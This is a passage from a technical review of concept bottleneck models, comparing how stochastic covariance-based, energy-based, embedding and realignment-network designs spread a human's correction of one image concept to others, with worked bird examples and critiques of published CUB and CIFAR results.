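The same layer fits into a concept embedding model (CEM). Park replaces each concept's separately computed probability with the latent class average, Σₖ πₖ(x) pₖⱼ(x), and keeps the "present" and "absent" vectors and the label predictor. When a person confirms the breast in the two-class example, the breast gets its pure "present" vector, the class weights change, and the belly's blend moves from 50% to 82% "present".

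The label predictor receives one blend per concept, computed from that concept's overall probability, so it gets no information about how the uncorrected concepts are correlated with each other. If breast and belly are both uncorrected and both have probability 0.5, it receives the same two half-and-half blends whether the concepts always occur together or are unrelated. The hard version keeps this information because it samples whole lists of concepts.

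The embedding version still improved substantially. Its AUC rose from 87.5% to 99.3% on CUB, from 79.1% to 87.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 44.3% to 53.3% on CIFAR-100. Accuracy before corrections improved on the first two datasets and fell from 42.4% to 41.9% on the third, a difference within the noise. The gains are large partly because the starting point was weak. CEMs can be trained on corrections, but Park left this out for both versions. The comparison is fair, though a CEM trained on corrections would probably respond better to them and leave less for the latent classes to add.

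## How does a covariance matrix carry a correction from one concept to others?

Vandenhirtz and colleagues introduced the stochastic CBM in 2024, two years before the latent class model. The stochastic CBM links concepts through their logits instead of through hidden classes. It treats the logits as random variables, and a covariance matrix gives how strongly each pair varies together. When a person corrects one concept, the model moves that concept's logit and shifts the others in proportion to their covariance with it.

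The formula for this shift needs a logit, but the person only says "present" or "absent", so the model needs a rule for converting that answer into a logit. The rule Vandenhirtz and colleagues proposed often gives a logit that is too extreme, which moves the other concepts too far.

### Logits that vary together

For an image x, the network computes a mean logit for each concept, and these means form the list μ(x). The covariance matrix Σ(x) has one row and one column per concept. Its diagonal holds the variances, which express how unsure the model is about each logit. The other entries hold the covariances, one for each pair such as breast and belly. The model then draws a complete list of logits η from the multivariate normal distribution, the bell curve's equivalent in many dimensions:

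η ~ N(μ(x), Σ(x))

It samples 0s and 1s from each list of logits, as a hard CBM does, and averages the label predictions over many draws.

Given a draw of η, the concepts are independent, just as they are given a latent class. They become dependent because one draw sets all the logits at once. If the breast and belly logits have a positive covariance, a draw with a high breast logit usually has a high belly logit too.

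For 112 concepts, the matrix has only 6,328 distinct entries, but the model can represent dependence only between pairs of concepts. In the earlier artificial example, the number of concepts present out of ten is always even. Any two of those concepts are independent, so every covariance between them is zero and the model misses the rule.

Not every table of numbers is a valid covariance matrix. If the breast logit moves closely with the crown, and the crown with the belly, then breast and belly can't be unrelated. To rule out such contradictions, the network computes a triangular matrix L, called the Cholesky factor, and sets Σ = LLᵀ. Any L with positive numbers on its diagonal gives a valid covariance matrix. L also makes sampling easy, because the model can draw independent standard normal numbers ε and compute η = μ + Lε. With variances of 2 and a covariance of 1.6, this gives:

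breast logit = its mean + 1.41ε₁

belly logit = its mean + 1.13ε₁ + 0.85ε₂

The number ε₁ moves both logits, and ε₂ moves only the belly.

Strongly correlated logits don't guarantee strongly correlated concepts, because the model still draws each 0 or 1 by chance. Suppose both logits have mean 0 and variance 2. Even if they were always equal, confirming a yellow breast would raise the probability of a yellow belly only from 0.5 to 0.64, short of the 0.8 in the first bird example. Reaching 0.8 requires larger variances, which push the probabilities in each draw closer to 0 or 1.

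### Learning the covariance

The training loss has three terms. The first is the negative log-probability of the image's full list of annotated concepts. No closed formula gives this probability when the logits are normally distributed, so the model estimates it from M draws:

−log [ (1/M) × Σₘ Πᵢ p(cᵢ | ηᵢ⁽ᵐ⁾) ]

The model multiplies the concepts' probabilities within each draw, then averages the products over the draws. Suppose one draw gives breast and belly a probability of 0.9 each, another gives them 0.1 each, and the bird has both. The estimate is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41. Averaging each concept's probability before multiplying would give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and lose the dependence between the concepts. The loss is therefore lower when the covariances match how concepts occur together.

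Park objects that this estimate is biased. The logarithm is concave, so the log of an average over a limited number of draws is too low on average. More draws reduce the bias but take more computation.

The second term is the error in the label, computed from the averaged predictions. The third is a penalty on the precision matrix, which is the inverse of Σ. An off-diagonal entry of zero in this matrix means that two logits are independent once all the others are known. Penalising these entries discourages direct links between pairs but leaves indirect ones possible. For example, breast and belly can be correlated without a direct link if each is linked to "primary colour: yellow".

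The penalty is meant to stop the model from fitting accidental dependencies, and it works best against weak ones. If two concepts nearly always occur together in the training data, linking them lowers the first term by more than it raises the penalty, whether or not the correlation holds elsewhere.

The penalty has to ignore the sign of each entry. The off-diagonal precision for the pair above is −1.11, which is negative because the covariance between the two logits is positive. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues, 2025) writes the penalty as a plain sum, which would reward this link instead of discouraging it. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* averages the absolute values over all pairs, which is surely what was meant.

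### One matrix for all images, or one for each

Vandenhirtz and colleagues offered two versions. The global version learns one covariance matrix for all images, so only the means depend on the image. In the per-image, or amortized, version, the network computes a new Cholesky factor for each image.

A user can easily inspect the global matrix to see which concepts the model links before making any correction, and can object if it links "yellow belly" to an implausible concept. Neither the chain nor a separate correction network offers such a table. Dividing each covariance by the two concepts' standard deviations gives a correlation, which allows a fair comparison between pairs. The precision matrix is also useful because it separates direct links from indirect ones.

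But a single global matrix can't adapt to what a photograph shows. It shifts the belly's logit by the same amount whether a branch hides the bird's underside or the whole bird is in clear view. The only safeguard is that a logit far from zero can shift somewhat without changing its probability much. A global matrix also averages out correlations that change sign from one kind of image to another, as in the zero-correlation example by Dembczyński and colleagues.

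The per-image version can represent all of this, but it has to learn far more. With the 892 concepts of CIFAR-100, it must compute nearly 400,000 numbers for each image.

Park reran both versions and a hard CBM and got results close to those Vandenhirtz and colleagues published. The AUC is again the average label accuracy over the intervention curve, with the uncertainty policy choosing the questions.

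| Label accuracy (%) | Hard CBM | Global matrix | Per-image matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, before corrections | 58.8 | 58.1 | 59.1 |
| Synthetic, AUC | 70.8 | 74.9 | 74.8 |
| CUB, before corrections | 67.3 | 67.7 | 69.9 |
| CUB, AUC | 96.0 | 97.6 | 98.0 |
| CIFAR-10, before corrections | 68.8 | 70.1 | 70.9 |
| CIFAR-10, AUC | 81.9 | 82.5 | 83.0 |
| CIFAR-100, before corrections | 38.0 | 39.8 | 38.2 |
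| CIFAR-100, AUC | 45.2 | 47.6 | 48.5 |

Both versions have a higher AUC than the hard CBM on all four datasets. The per-image matrix has a higher AUC than the global one on all three image datasets, but on the synthetic data they differ by far less than the variation between training runs. Before corrections, the global matrix does better than the per-image one on CIFAR-100, perhaps because 45,000 training images are too few to learn so many covariances per image.

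The gains are modest outside the synthetic data, and a simpler change can match them. On CIFAR-10, the per-image covariance raised the AUC by about one point. Training the label predictor on both true and predicted concept lists raised it by another point, and raised the hard CBM's AUC by the same amount.

The covariance also improves calibration, which is how closely the predicted probabilities match how often concepts are present. On CIFAR-10, the average calibration error per concept was 5.2% for the hard CBM, 3.0% with a global matrix and 2.4% with a per-image one. The per-image version had the lowest error of the three on every dataset. Calibration matters for corrections because the uncertainty policy uses these probabilities to choose which concepts to ask the human about.

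The Gaussian captures only part of the dependence between bird concepts. On CUB, the Gaussian with a per-image matrix had a negative log-likelihood of 9.2 for the full concept list, compared with 16.6 for the hard CBM and 1.2 for the latent class model. Sampling bias inflates the Gaussian's figure somewhat.

### From one logit to the others

Now suppose that a person has corrected the concepts in a set S, and that the model has assigned them the logits η_S. Write R for the remaining concepts. The standard formulas for a normal distribution give the new means and covariances of their logits:

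new μ_R = μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (η_S − μ_S)

new Σ_RR = Σ_RR − Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ Σ_SR

The subscripts denote blocks of the matrix, so Σ_RS holds the covariances between remaining and corrected concepts. The difference η_S − μ_S is how far the correction moved each logit from its predicted mean.

When a person corrects only one concept, the matrix algebra reduces to a ratio, the covariance divided by the breast's variance. The belly's mean logit shifts by this ratio times the shift in the breast's logit. With a covariance of 1.6 and variances of 2, the ratio is 0.8, so raising the breast's logit by 1 raises the belly's mean logit by 0.8. The belly's variance falls from 2 to 2 − 1.6²/2 = 0.72, whichever answer the person gave.

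When a person has corrected several concepts, the inverse Σ_SS⁻¹ prevents the model from counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the crown has the same variance and covariances as the breast and belly. If correcting the breast and crown raises each of their logits by 1, the belly's logit rises by 0.89 rather than 1.6, because the second correction mostly repeats the information in the first.

These formulas are exact when the logits are known. But a logit is a number the model computes internally, and nobody can observe its true value in a photograph.

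### Which logit does "yes" stand for?

Certainty corresponds to an infinite logit, which the formula can't use. Hoffmann and colleagues compare four ways of choosing a finite one:

- The hard strategy uses the logit of a probability very close to 0 or 1.
- The simple percentile strategy uses the logit of 0.05 or 0.95.
- The empirical percentile strategy uses the 5th or 95th percentile of the concept's predictions on the training set, as Koh and colleagues did.
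- The confidence-region strategy, which Vandenhirtz and colleagues designed for the stochastic CBM, uses the predicted distribution for this particular image.

Fixed targets can move a logit the wrong way. Suppose the model gives a yellow breast a logit of 4, or a probability of 0.98, and the person confirms that the breast is yellow. The simple percentile strategy then lowers the logit by 1.06, to 2.94, which is a probability of 0.95. With the ratio of 0.8, the belly's logit falls by 0.85, so confirming a yellow breast makes the model less confident that the belly is yellow.

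This flaw affects only the corrected concept in a standard CBM, but in a stochastic CBM it spreads to correlated concepts. It probably explains one of the worst results that Hoffmann and colleagues report. With a global matrix and questions in random order, the simple percentile strategy had an AUC of 83.9% on CUB, while a standard CBM without propagation reached 89.3%. Random questions often concern concepts that the model already predicts correctly and confidently.

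The confidence-region strategy rests on two requirements. The new logits should make the person's answers as probable as possible, and they should remain plausible under the model's own prediction. In symbols, the model chooses η_S to

maximise log p(c_S | η_S)

subject to (η_S − μ_S)ᵀ Σ_SS⁻¹ (η_S − μ_S) ≤ χ²(0.99)

The left-hand side of the constraint is the squared distance from the predicted means, measured in units of the model's uncertainty. The right-hand side is the limit within which 99% of draws would fall, which is 6.63 for one corrected concept and 9.21 for two. Another constraint lets each logit move only towards the person's answer, which prevents the mistake with the confident breast prediction.

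Under the constraint, how far the logits move also depends on whether the person's answers fit together. Suppose the breast and belly logits both have mean 0, with the same variances and covariance as before. If the person says both are yellow, the rule moves each logit by 4.07. If the person says only the breast is yellow, the rule moves the logits in opposite directions by 1.36 each, because that combination is unlikely under the model.

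### A worked correction

Suppose a model predicts a mean logit of −1 for a yellow breast and −0.5 for a yellow belly in a photograph. A person then reports that the breast is yellow.

1. A higher breast logit always makes this answer more probable, so the rule goes to the edge of the region.
2. The edge lies where the squared shift divided by the variance equals 6.63. The shift is √(6.63 × 2) = 3.64, so the breast's logit goes from −1 to 2.64.
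3. The belly's mean logit shifts by 0.8 × 3.64 = 2.91, from −0.5 to 2.41.

The sigmoid turns these two belly logits into probabilities of 0.38 and 0.92. The model averages over draws of the logit, which brings the probabilities a little closer to 0.5, so its probability of a yellow belly rises from 0.41 to 0.90.

Exact conditioning gives a very different result. The person's answer is evidence about the breast's logit, but weak evidence, because a logit of 0 produces "present" half of the time and even a logit of −1 does so 27% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the new distribution of the logit is proportional to the old bell curve multiplied by the sigmoid. Integration by parts gives the expected shift. If v is the variance and s is the sigmoid of the logit, it is

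v × E[s(1 − s)] / E[s]

with both averages taken over the old distribution. Numerical integration gives E[s] = 0.325 and E[s(1 − s)] = 0.162, so the expected shift is 2 × 0.162/0.325, or about 1.0. The confidence-region rule moved the logit 3.64 times as far.

The error carries over to the belly. Its mean logit should rise by 0.8, to 0.3, and its variance should fall only to 1.64, since the breast's logit is still uncertain. The rule treats that logit as known, so it gives the belly a variance of 0.72 as well as a mean that is too high. The exact probability of a yellow belly after the correction is 0.56. The same calculation for the opposite answer completes the comparison:

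| The person's answer | Model's probability of this answer | Yellow belly, by the rule | Yellow belly, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast is yellow | 0.325 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Breast is not yellow | 0.675 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Average over both answers | | 0.32 | 0.41 |

The last row applies one of the two tests for exact conditioning. Merely asking a question should leave the average at its previous value of 0.41, but the rule lowers it to 0.32, so the update is inconsistent with the model's own probabilities. The rule passes the other test, that the order of corrections makes no difference, because it solves for all the corrected concepts together.

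### When the rule overshoots

For a single correction, the rule always moves the logit by 2.58 standard deviations, or 2.58√v, where v is the logit's variance. The expected shift under exact conditioning is at most v, because s(1 − s) is never larger than s. When v is below 6.6, 2.58√v is larger than v, so the rule overshoots for every photograph and answer. At higher variances, the rule can also fall short when a person contradicts a confident prediction.

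The overshoot is greatest when the person confirms what the model already predicted. Suppose the breast's mean logit is 3, so the model gives a yellow breast a probability of 0.91. Confirming this adds little information, so exact conditioning raises the breast's logit by only 0.15, but the rule still raises it by 3.64. If the belly's mean logit is −0.5, the rule again raises it to 2.41, which reverses the model's prediction for the belly.

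Park points out that the exact update has no closed formula because it requires an integral over all the logits. The model could still estimate the update by drawing lists of logits as usual and weighting them by the person's answers, as the chain does, but this would have the same weakness when an answer is surprising.

### Does the overshoot show up in experiments?

Park reports that the stochastic CBM's label accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 drops after the first few corrections, and attributes this to the update. According to Park, the model moves the corrected logit to a fixed value and shifts the other logits with it, which does the most harm when the first concepts corrected are very uncertain.

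That description fits the percentile strategies better than the confidence region, which fixes the length of the push rather than its end point. The argument still holds, though, because the uncertainty policy tends to query high-variance concepts first, and the rule pushes their logits furthest. The policy favours these concepts because a large variance draws a concept's average probability towards 0.5.

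The drop is brief when the uncertainty policy chooses the questions. The per-image version's accuracy on CIFAR-10 starts at 70.9% and is 71.4% after five corrections. If the questions come in random order, five corrections lower its accuracy to 67.4%, even though every answer matches the annotations. This is consistent with confirmations causing the largest overshoot, because the model already predicts 86% of these concepts correctly, so random questions mostly confirm its predictions. A third policy, which picks the concept whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about the label, raises the same model's accuracy to 78.7% after five corrections.

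Vandenhirtz and colleagues, by contrast, reported that their model made corrections significantly more effective on both synthetic data and images. The two reports are compatible because the stochastic CBM in Park's runs also averaged higher than the hard CBM over the CIFAR-10 curve, despite the early dip.

CUB shows no such harm. Even in random order, five corrections raise the per-image version's accuracy from 69.9% to 76.1%. Large updates are often justified there, because the annotations never vary within a species. The comparison of strategies by Hoffmann and colleagues, which uses only CUB, agrees with this. These are the AUCs for label accuracy with a stochastic CBM:

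| AUC (%) on CUB | Global, uncertainty policy | Global, random order | Per-image, uncertainty policy | Per-image, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 96.7 | 90.9 | 96.5 | 92.3 |
| Simple percentile | 94.5 | 83.9 | 96.5 | 91.0 |
| Empirical percentile | 95.7 | 90.1 | 96.5 | 92.3 |
| Confidence region | 96.3 | 89.6 | 96.6 | 92.0 |

The hard strategy, which ignores how plausible a value is under the model, does best in three of the four columns. The confidence region often gives better concept accuracy, especially with a per-image matrix. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that no strategy is best everywhere and advise users to compare them on their own data.

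The choice of logit also matters less with a per-image matrix. Under the uncertainty policy, its four AUCs span less than 0.2 points, compared with more than two points for the global version. The covariances in a per-image matrix can be smaller when the photograph is clear, which limits the damage from a badly chosen logit.

None of these experiments isolates the overshoot. A direct test would keep one trained model and replace only the confidence-region rule with a sampled version of the exact update. If the early dip on CIFAR-10 disappeared, the rule would be the cause. If it remained, the learned covariances or the label predictor would be the more likely cause.

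### Adding a covariance matrix to a trained model

A stochastic CBM normally requires training the whole network from scratch. Hoffmann and colleagues instead add the covariance to an already trained CBM. Their post-hoc version uses the existing concept logits as the means μ(x) and freezes the image network, the concept predictor and the label predictor. The only new part is a small module that supplies Σ, either as one global matrix or through a linear layer that computes a matrix for each image. They train this module with the same three-part loss as the original stochastic CBM.

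On CUB, training the global module took about 12 minutes, compared with two hours for the CBM itself. Someone without a CBM saves no time, because training both takes about as long as training a stochastic CBM from scratch.

| CUB, global matrix | Label accuracy before corrections (%) | AUC (%) | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 67.4 | 95.5 | 120 |
| Stochastic CBM, trained from scratch | 65.5 | 96.7 | 136 |
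| Post-hoc version | 68.4 | 96.8 | 12, plus the CBM |
| Post-hoc version, trained on corrections | 68.2 | 97.0 | 235, plus the CBM |

Label accuracy rose by a point before anyone made a correction, although concept accuracy stayed at 94.9%. Concept accuracy could hardly have changed, because the bell curve is symmetric around the old logit, and so a concept with a probability above 0.5 stays above 0.5. The gain must come from the frozen label predictor now receiving less extreme probabilities for each concept and lists of concepts that fit together better.

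The post-hoc and fully trained versions have similar AUCs, but the fully trained model is ahead at the start of the curve, after the first few corrections. Training the means, the covariance and the label predictor together lets them adapt to each other, whereas the post-hoc module uses means that were trained as if the concepts were independent.

The last row of the table shows an attempt to close this gap. At each training step, the program corrects a random fifth of the concepts, computes the loss after the update, and averages over 20 such selections per image. This version overtakes the fully trained model in label accuracy after about 20 corrections, but it takes nearly 20 times as long to train as the simple post-hoc version. It also becomes specialised. Its AUC is 97.1% with the hard strategy, which was used in training, but falls to 93.8% when the confidence region supplies the logits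 and to 90.4% with empirical percentiles. When questions come in random order, its AUC is only 88.5% even with the hard strategy, slightly below the ordinary CBM.

Switching off the covariance module in the simple, post-hoc version restores the original CBM's predictions exactly. This is useful in a regulated field such as medicine, where a hospital could keep the predictions a regulator has approved and use the module only when a doctor makes a correction. However, the evidence comes only from CUB, the dataset where large updates do the least harm. The post-hoc version still needs to be tested on data like CIFAR-10, where the original version had trouble.

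### Updating variables that have no name

The same Gaussian can include variables other than concepts. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* deals with concept sets that are too small to determine the label. One of its tests keeps 22 of the 112 CUB concepts, and another keeps 9 of the 85 in AwA2. The model adds 20 residual variables, which have no human-readable meaning, to capture whatever else helps predict the label.

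Earlier designs with such residual variables usually left them unchanged when a person corrected a concept, so the label predictor could receive a corrected breast concept alongside residuals that still reflected the mistake. Here the concepts and residuals share one covariance matrix, and the formulas above update both. The model sets the corrected logit with the empirical percentile strategy instead of the confidence region.

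This works only if the residuals are moderately related to the concepts. A correction doesn't reach residuals that are independent of the concepts, and residuals that are nearly copies of them add no information. Training therefore includes a fourth loss, which penalises any error left in the predicted label after all the named concepts are set to their true values and the residuals are updated. This loss discourages the label predictor from relying on the residuals so heavily that corrections no longer affect its prediction.

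The residual model recovers much of the accuracy that a stochastic CBM loses with an incomplete concept set, and corrections remain effective. But a correction may change the label through a link that nobody can check, such as one between the breast and residual variable 14, whereas a user can check whether a link between breast and belly makes sense.

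## How do energy-based models spread a correction?

A covariance matrix links concepts only in pairs. *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) avoids this limit with a neural network that scores a whole list of concepts together with a label. The score, called an energy, is lower when the concepts and label fit together better. A yellow breast, a yellow belly and the label "Kentucky warbler" should have a low energy together, and replacing the yellow belly with a grey one should raise it.

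When a person corrects a concept, the energy-based CBM searches for the values of the other concepts and the label that give the lowest energy. In experiments, it predicted concepts better after corrections than a standard CBM, but labels worse.

### From energies to probabilities

An energy-based model turns each alternative's energy E into a probability by computing e^(−E) and dividing it by the total for all alternatives. If the energy is 0 when breast and belly match and 1.39 when they differ, e^(−E) is 1 for each of the two matching combinations and about 0.25 for each of the other two, for a total of 2.5. Each matching combination therefore has a probability of 0.4 and each of the others 0.1, as in the first bird table. Confirming a yellow breast leaves one combination with a yellow belly, whose value is 1, and one without, whose value is 0.25, so the probability of a yellow belly rises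 from 0.5 to 1/1.25 = 0.8.

Adding energies multiplies the corresponding probabilities, so a model can add the energies from several networks, each of which scores one part of the problem.

### The three networks

An image network first extracts features from the photograph. The model also learns one vector for each label and two for each concept, "present" and "absent". Unlike in a CEM, these vectors are the same for every image. Three networks compute energies from them:

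- The input–label network takes the image features and a label's vector, and gives a low energy if the species fits the photograph.
- The input–concept network does the same for each concept separately, and the model adds up the results.
- The concept–label network takes the vectors of all the concepts and of the label, but not the image.

The total energy is a weighted sum:

E(x, c, y) = E_xy(x, y) + λ_c × Σₖ E_xc(x, cₖ) + λ_g × E_cy(c, y)

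Only the last term, E_cy, links the concepts to each other. The first doesn't contain them, and the second has a separate term for each concept, which amounts to the independence assumption of a standard CBM. Without E_cy, correcting one concept would leave the others unchanged.

The concept–label energy can spread a correction in two ways. It can be low for concepts that usually occur together, whatever the species. It can also work through the label, because a yellow breast makes yellow species fit better, and those species fit better with a yellow belly. This second way resembles the latent class model, with the species as the classes.

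During training, the dataset supplies the true concepts and label, and each network has its own loss. The input–label network learns to give the true species a lower energy than the other 199, and the input–concept network learns to distinguish present concepts from absent ones. The concept–label network would ideally compare the true combination of concepts and label with every other combination, but CUB has about 10³⁶ of them, so it uses a sample. Training also flips a fifth of the concepts in a fifth of the examples to prepare this network for mistaken concepts.

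Because the losses are separate, training never fits the total energy to the probability of a complete answer for an image. The total energy can therefore count the same evidence twice. Suppose the yellow pixels in a photograph give a yellow belly and a yellow species a probability of 0.8 each, and the two always go together. The probability of both should then be about 0.8, but adding the energies with equal weights multiplies the probabilities, which gives 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 0.94.

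### Searching for the lowest energy

Xu and colleagues state the exact update after a person has corrected the concepts in a set S:

p(c_rest, y | x, c_S) = e^(−E(x, c, y)) / Σ e^(−E(x, c′, y′))

The sum covers every label y′ combined with every concept list c′ that agrees with the corrections. It conditions exactly on the corrections, using the model's own energies. But after one correction on CUB, the sum has 200 × 2¹¹¹ terms, or about 5 × 10³⁵. In the latent class model, a similar sum split into small factors because the concepts were independent within each class. Here it doesn't split, because E_cy is a neural network that takes all the concepts as input together.

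The model therefore looks only for the combination with the lowest energy, which is also the most probable one. Trying every combination would take just as long as the sum, so the search lets each concept take any value between 0 and 1 and moves downhill:

1. Each uncorrected concept and each label gets a starting score. The corrected concepts stay at the person's values throughout.
2. The sigmoid function turns the concept scores into values between 0 and 1. A similar function, softmax, turns the label scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.
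3. The model blends the "present" and "absent" vectors of each concept in these proportions, weights the label vectors in the same way, and computes the total energy.
4. It calculates how the energy would change with each score, and moves every score a small step in the direction that lowers the energy.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the energy settles, then rounds the concepts to 0 or 1 and picks the label with the highest value.

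The networks don't change during the search. Xu and colleagues use the same program to make the initial prediction and to respond to corrections.

The lowest-energy combination can give a single concept its less likely value. Suppose that after a correction, belly and crown are both yellow with probability 0.4, only the crown is yellow with probability 0.3, and neither is yellow with probability 0.3. The search should return the first combination, although the belly has a 0.6 probability of not being yellow. The search can also stop at a combination that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The values it ends with aren't the probabilities defined by the formula, which matters if the uncertainty policy uses them to choose the next question. Park adds that every correction requires a new optimization.

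### How far does a correction travel?

Xu and colleagues weighted the input–label, input–concept and concept–label energies 1:1:0.01 in the search. Only the concept–label energy links concepts, and its weight is so small that most corrections should barely change other concepts.

Suppose the model gives a yellow belly a probability of 0.4 from the photograph alone, which is an energy difference of 0.41 against yellow. A person confirms that the breast is yellow, and the concept–label network favours a matching belly by 1.39, as in the earlier example. With equal weights, the probability of a yellow belly rises to 0.73 and the model's prediction changes to yellow. With a weight of 0.01 on the concept–label network, the correction contributes only 0.014, and the probability stays at 0.40.

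At this weight, a correction can change another concept only if that concept is almost undecided from the photograph, or if the concept–label network has learned very large energy differences. Large differences are plausible on CUB because many concept lists fit no species, so the ratio alone doesn't determine how far a correction spreads.

The small weight keeps the label predictions more accurate. When Xu and colleagues raised it from 0.01 to 1, label accuracy before corrections fell from 81.2% to 75.6% on CUB and from 34.3% to 16.6% on CelebA. The eight CelebA concepts don't determine the label, so a label that has to agree closely with them is often wrong.

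However, the 1:1:0.01 ratio may not apply to corrections. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) retrained the model, used Xu and colleagues' correction procedure, and listed its weights as 0:0:3. These weights remove both terms that involve the image from the energy, so the photograph matters only through the concept values from the first prediction. A correction could then spread too far. If the photograph clearly shows a grey belly and a person confirms a yellow breast, no term in the energy ties the belly's colour to the photograph.

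### Why all the concepts can be right so much more often

Before any corrections, the energy-based model most clearly outperforms the others at getting complete lists of concepts right. All the models compared use the same type of image network, and the figures are averages over five training runs.

| Accuracy before corrections (%) | Single concepts | All concepts of an image | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
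| CUB: standard CBM | 96.4 | 36.4 | 75.9 |
| CUB: CEM | 96.5 | 39.6 | 79.6 |
| CUB: energy-based CBM | 97.3 | 71.3 | 81.2 |
| CelebA: standard CBM | 83.7 | 38.1 | 24.6 |
| CelebA: CEM | 86.7 | 45.7 | 33.0 |
| CelebA: energy-based CBM | 87.6 | 47.8 | 34.3 |
| AwA2: standard CBM | 97.9 | 80.3 | 90.7 |
| AwA2: CEM | 97.8 | 79.6 | 90.8 |
| AwA2: energy-based CBM | 97.9 | 85.4 | 91.2 |

On CUB, the energy-based model gets every concept right for 71.3% of images and the CEM for 39.6%, although their accuracy on single concepts differs by less than one point. The gap is this large because the energy-based model concentrates its mistakes on fewer images. With 112 concepts, it averages about 3.0 mistakes per image and the CEM about 3.9. The energy-based model's mistakes all fall on 28.7% of the images, about 10.5 on each, while the CEM's fall on 60.4%, about 6.5 on each. If mistakes were independent,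 a model with 97.3% accuracy per concept would get all 112 right for only 5% of images.

If a model mistakes one species for another and lists the wrong bird's concepts, one would expect its errors to occur together. Such errors suit propagation because a single correction could in principle fix all ten.

Xu and colleagues say their model has this advantage because it uses correctly predicted concepts to help correct others. Their tests suggest that little of this correction happens during the search. When they cut the weight of the concept–label energy to 0.0001, the model still got every concept right for 67.9% of the CUB images, so at most 3.4 points of its 31.7-point lead over the CEM depend on that weight.

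Even those 3.4 points are doubtful. Every other setting tested gave 67.9% or 68.0%, regardless of which of the three weights changed or in which direction. The weights are unlikely to explain this pattern, so the 71.3% may come from a different training run. Most of the advantage probably arises in training, where the networks share image features and concept vectors.

The baselines were also weak on this measure. On CUB, the hard CBM that Havasi and colleagues had trained two years earlier came within a few points of the energy-based model, and their chain did better than the energy-based model. Comparisons between papers are rough, but these make it hard to attribute the whole gap between the energy-based model and its baselines to the energy function.

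### Better concepts but worse labels

Xu and colleagues then supplied the true values of a growing share of the concepts. The energy-based model had the highest concept accuracy at every step on all three datasets, both for single concepts and for complete lists. But its label accuracy was lower than the standard CBM's and the CEM's.

The model's lead on concepts doesn't prove that corrections spread, because the model was already ahead before anyone corrected a concept. A clearer test would measure accuracy on only the uncorrected concepts, with and without the concept–label energy.

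Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the label results. First, the competing models have a strict bottleneck, so correcting even a few concepts can greatly improve the label prediction, whereas in their own model the image also affects the label directly. Second, they trained the CEM with random corrections and their own model without them. They add that label accuracy wasn't their main aim.

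The first explanation fits the standard CBM, where the label can improve only if the concepts do. It fits the CEM less well, because a CEM's concept vectors also carry information from the image. Training on corrections is therefore the more likely reason for the CEM's lead.

Other results confirm that the energy-based model depends heavily on the direct route from input to label. On CUB, the input–label network alone reached 82.5% label accuracy, slightly more than the full model. Without that network, accuracy fell to 72.6%, below the standard CBM's 75.9%. With the 1:1:0.01 weights, even correcting every concept might not change the predicted label. Suppose the input–label network gives the wrong species a probability of 0.9 and the right one 0.1, an energy difference of 2.2. Because the concept–label network has a weight of only 0.01, its energies would have to favour the right species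 by more than 220 to reverse the prediction.

If the weights during corrections are 0:0:3, however, the model stops predicting the label directly from the image once a person has made a correction. This switch can itself lower accuracy. Skirzyński and colleagues observed the switch in a synthetic task where the model classifies drawings of robots using seven concepts, such as head shape. Before any corrections, the model predicts the label from the image and is right for 87.3% of robots. After up to one true correction per robot, it predicts the label from the concepts, most of which are still its own guesses, and accuracy falls to 85.0%. Correcting every concept raises accuracy to 91.0%.

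They also ran a control in which the corrections only repeated the model's own predictions. Label accuracy on the affected robots fell by an average of 11.2 points, even though no concept changed. When the corrections used the true values, accuracy fell by an average of only 1.6 points, so the correct values helped, but not enough to make up for losing the direct evidence from the image.

This is probably the better explanation for the 2024 results too, provided the original experiments used the same correction weights.

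### Can a user inspect the links between concepts?

Xu and colleagues also derive formulas for probabilities that don't refer to a particular photograph, such as the probability of a yellow belly given a yellow breast, within one species or across all of them. They compared the model's values with the true frequencies for 20 concepts that describe bill shape and wing colour. The average error was 0.0096 within one species, the black-and-white warbler, and 0.0017 across all species.

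The errors are small, but the test within a species is easy. Concepts never vary within a CUB species, so the true probabilities are 0 or 1, and Xu and colleagues also rounded the model's outputs to 0 or 1. A model that recognises the warbler and predicts the species' usual concepts will get nearly all of them right.

It is also hard to predict a correction's effect from these probabilities. The derivation treats the concepts as independent given the photograph, multiplies their separate probabilities, and then sums over all photographs. Summing over all species as well removes the label, so the result only shows how the predictions for breast and belly vary together across photographs. A standard CBM can produce such a table even though it doesn't propagate corrections, and Xu and colleagues include tables for a CBM and a CEM. In a stochastic CBM with a global covariance matrix, a user can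 inspect the matrix that controls the update. In the energy-based model, the update depends on the concept–label network, so a user who finds a suspicious link in the table can't tell whether correcting one concept would change the other.

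## Can a separate network update the other concepts after a correction?

Singhi and colleagues leave the CBM as it is and add a small second network that learns from examples how to update the concepts after a correction. They call this concept realignment. The network takes the concept values with the person's corrections filled in and returns new values for the rest. It needs no formula for how concepts depend on one another, and unlike the energy-based model, it doesn't search for an answer after each correction.

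On CUB and AwA2, realignment cuts the number of corrections needed to reach a given label accuracy by about a third. But its updates don't come from a single consistent set of probabilities, and they depend on how a program chose the questions during training.

### From a corrected list to a revised one

Suppose a CBM gives a yellow breast and a yellow belly a probability of 0.5 each and a yellow crown 0.4. A person confirms that the breast is yellow. The network receives the list (1, 0.5, 0.4) and might return (0.97, 0.8, 0.7). The 0.97 would weaken the person's answer, so the program puts the 1 back, and the label predictor receives (1, 0.8, 0.7). Write c̃ for the list that goes into the network and vᵢ(c̃) for its output for concept i. The revised value of concept i is then

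the person's value, if the person has corrected concept i

vᵢ(c̃), otherwise

After the next correction, the program goes back to the CBM's original list, fills in both answers and runs the network again.

The network has one to three hidden layers, each with 0.5, 1 or 2 times as many units as there are concepts. A network for CUB with two hidden layers of 112 units has only about 38,000 weights.

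### Training on simulated corrections

Training requires only the concept annotations that a CBM already needs. For each training image, a program stands in for the person:
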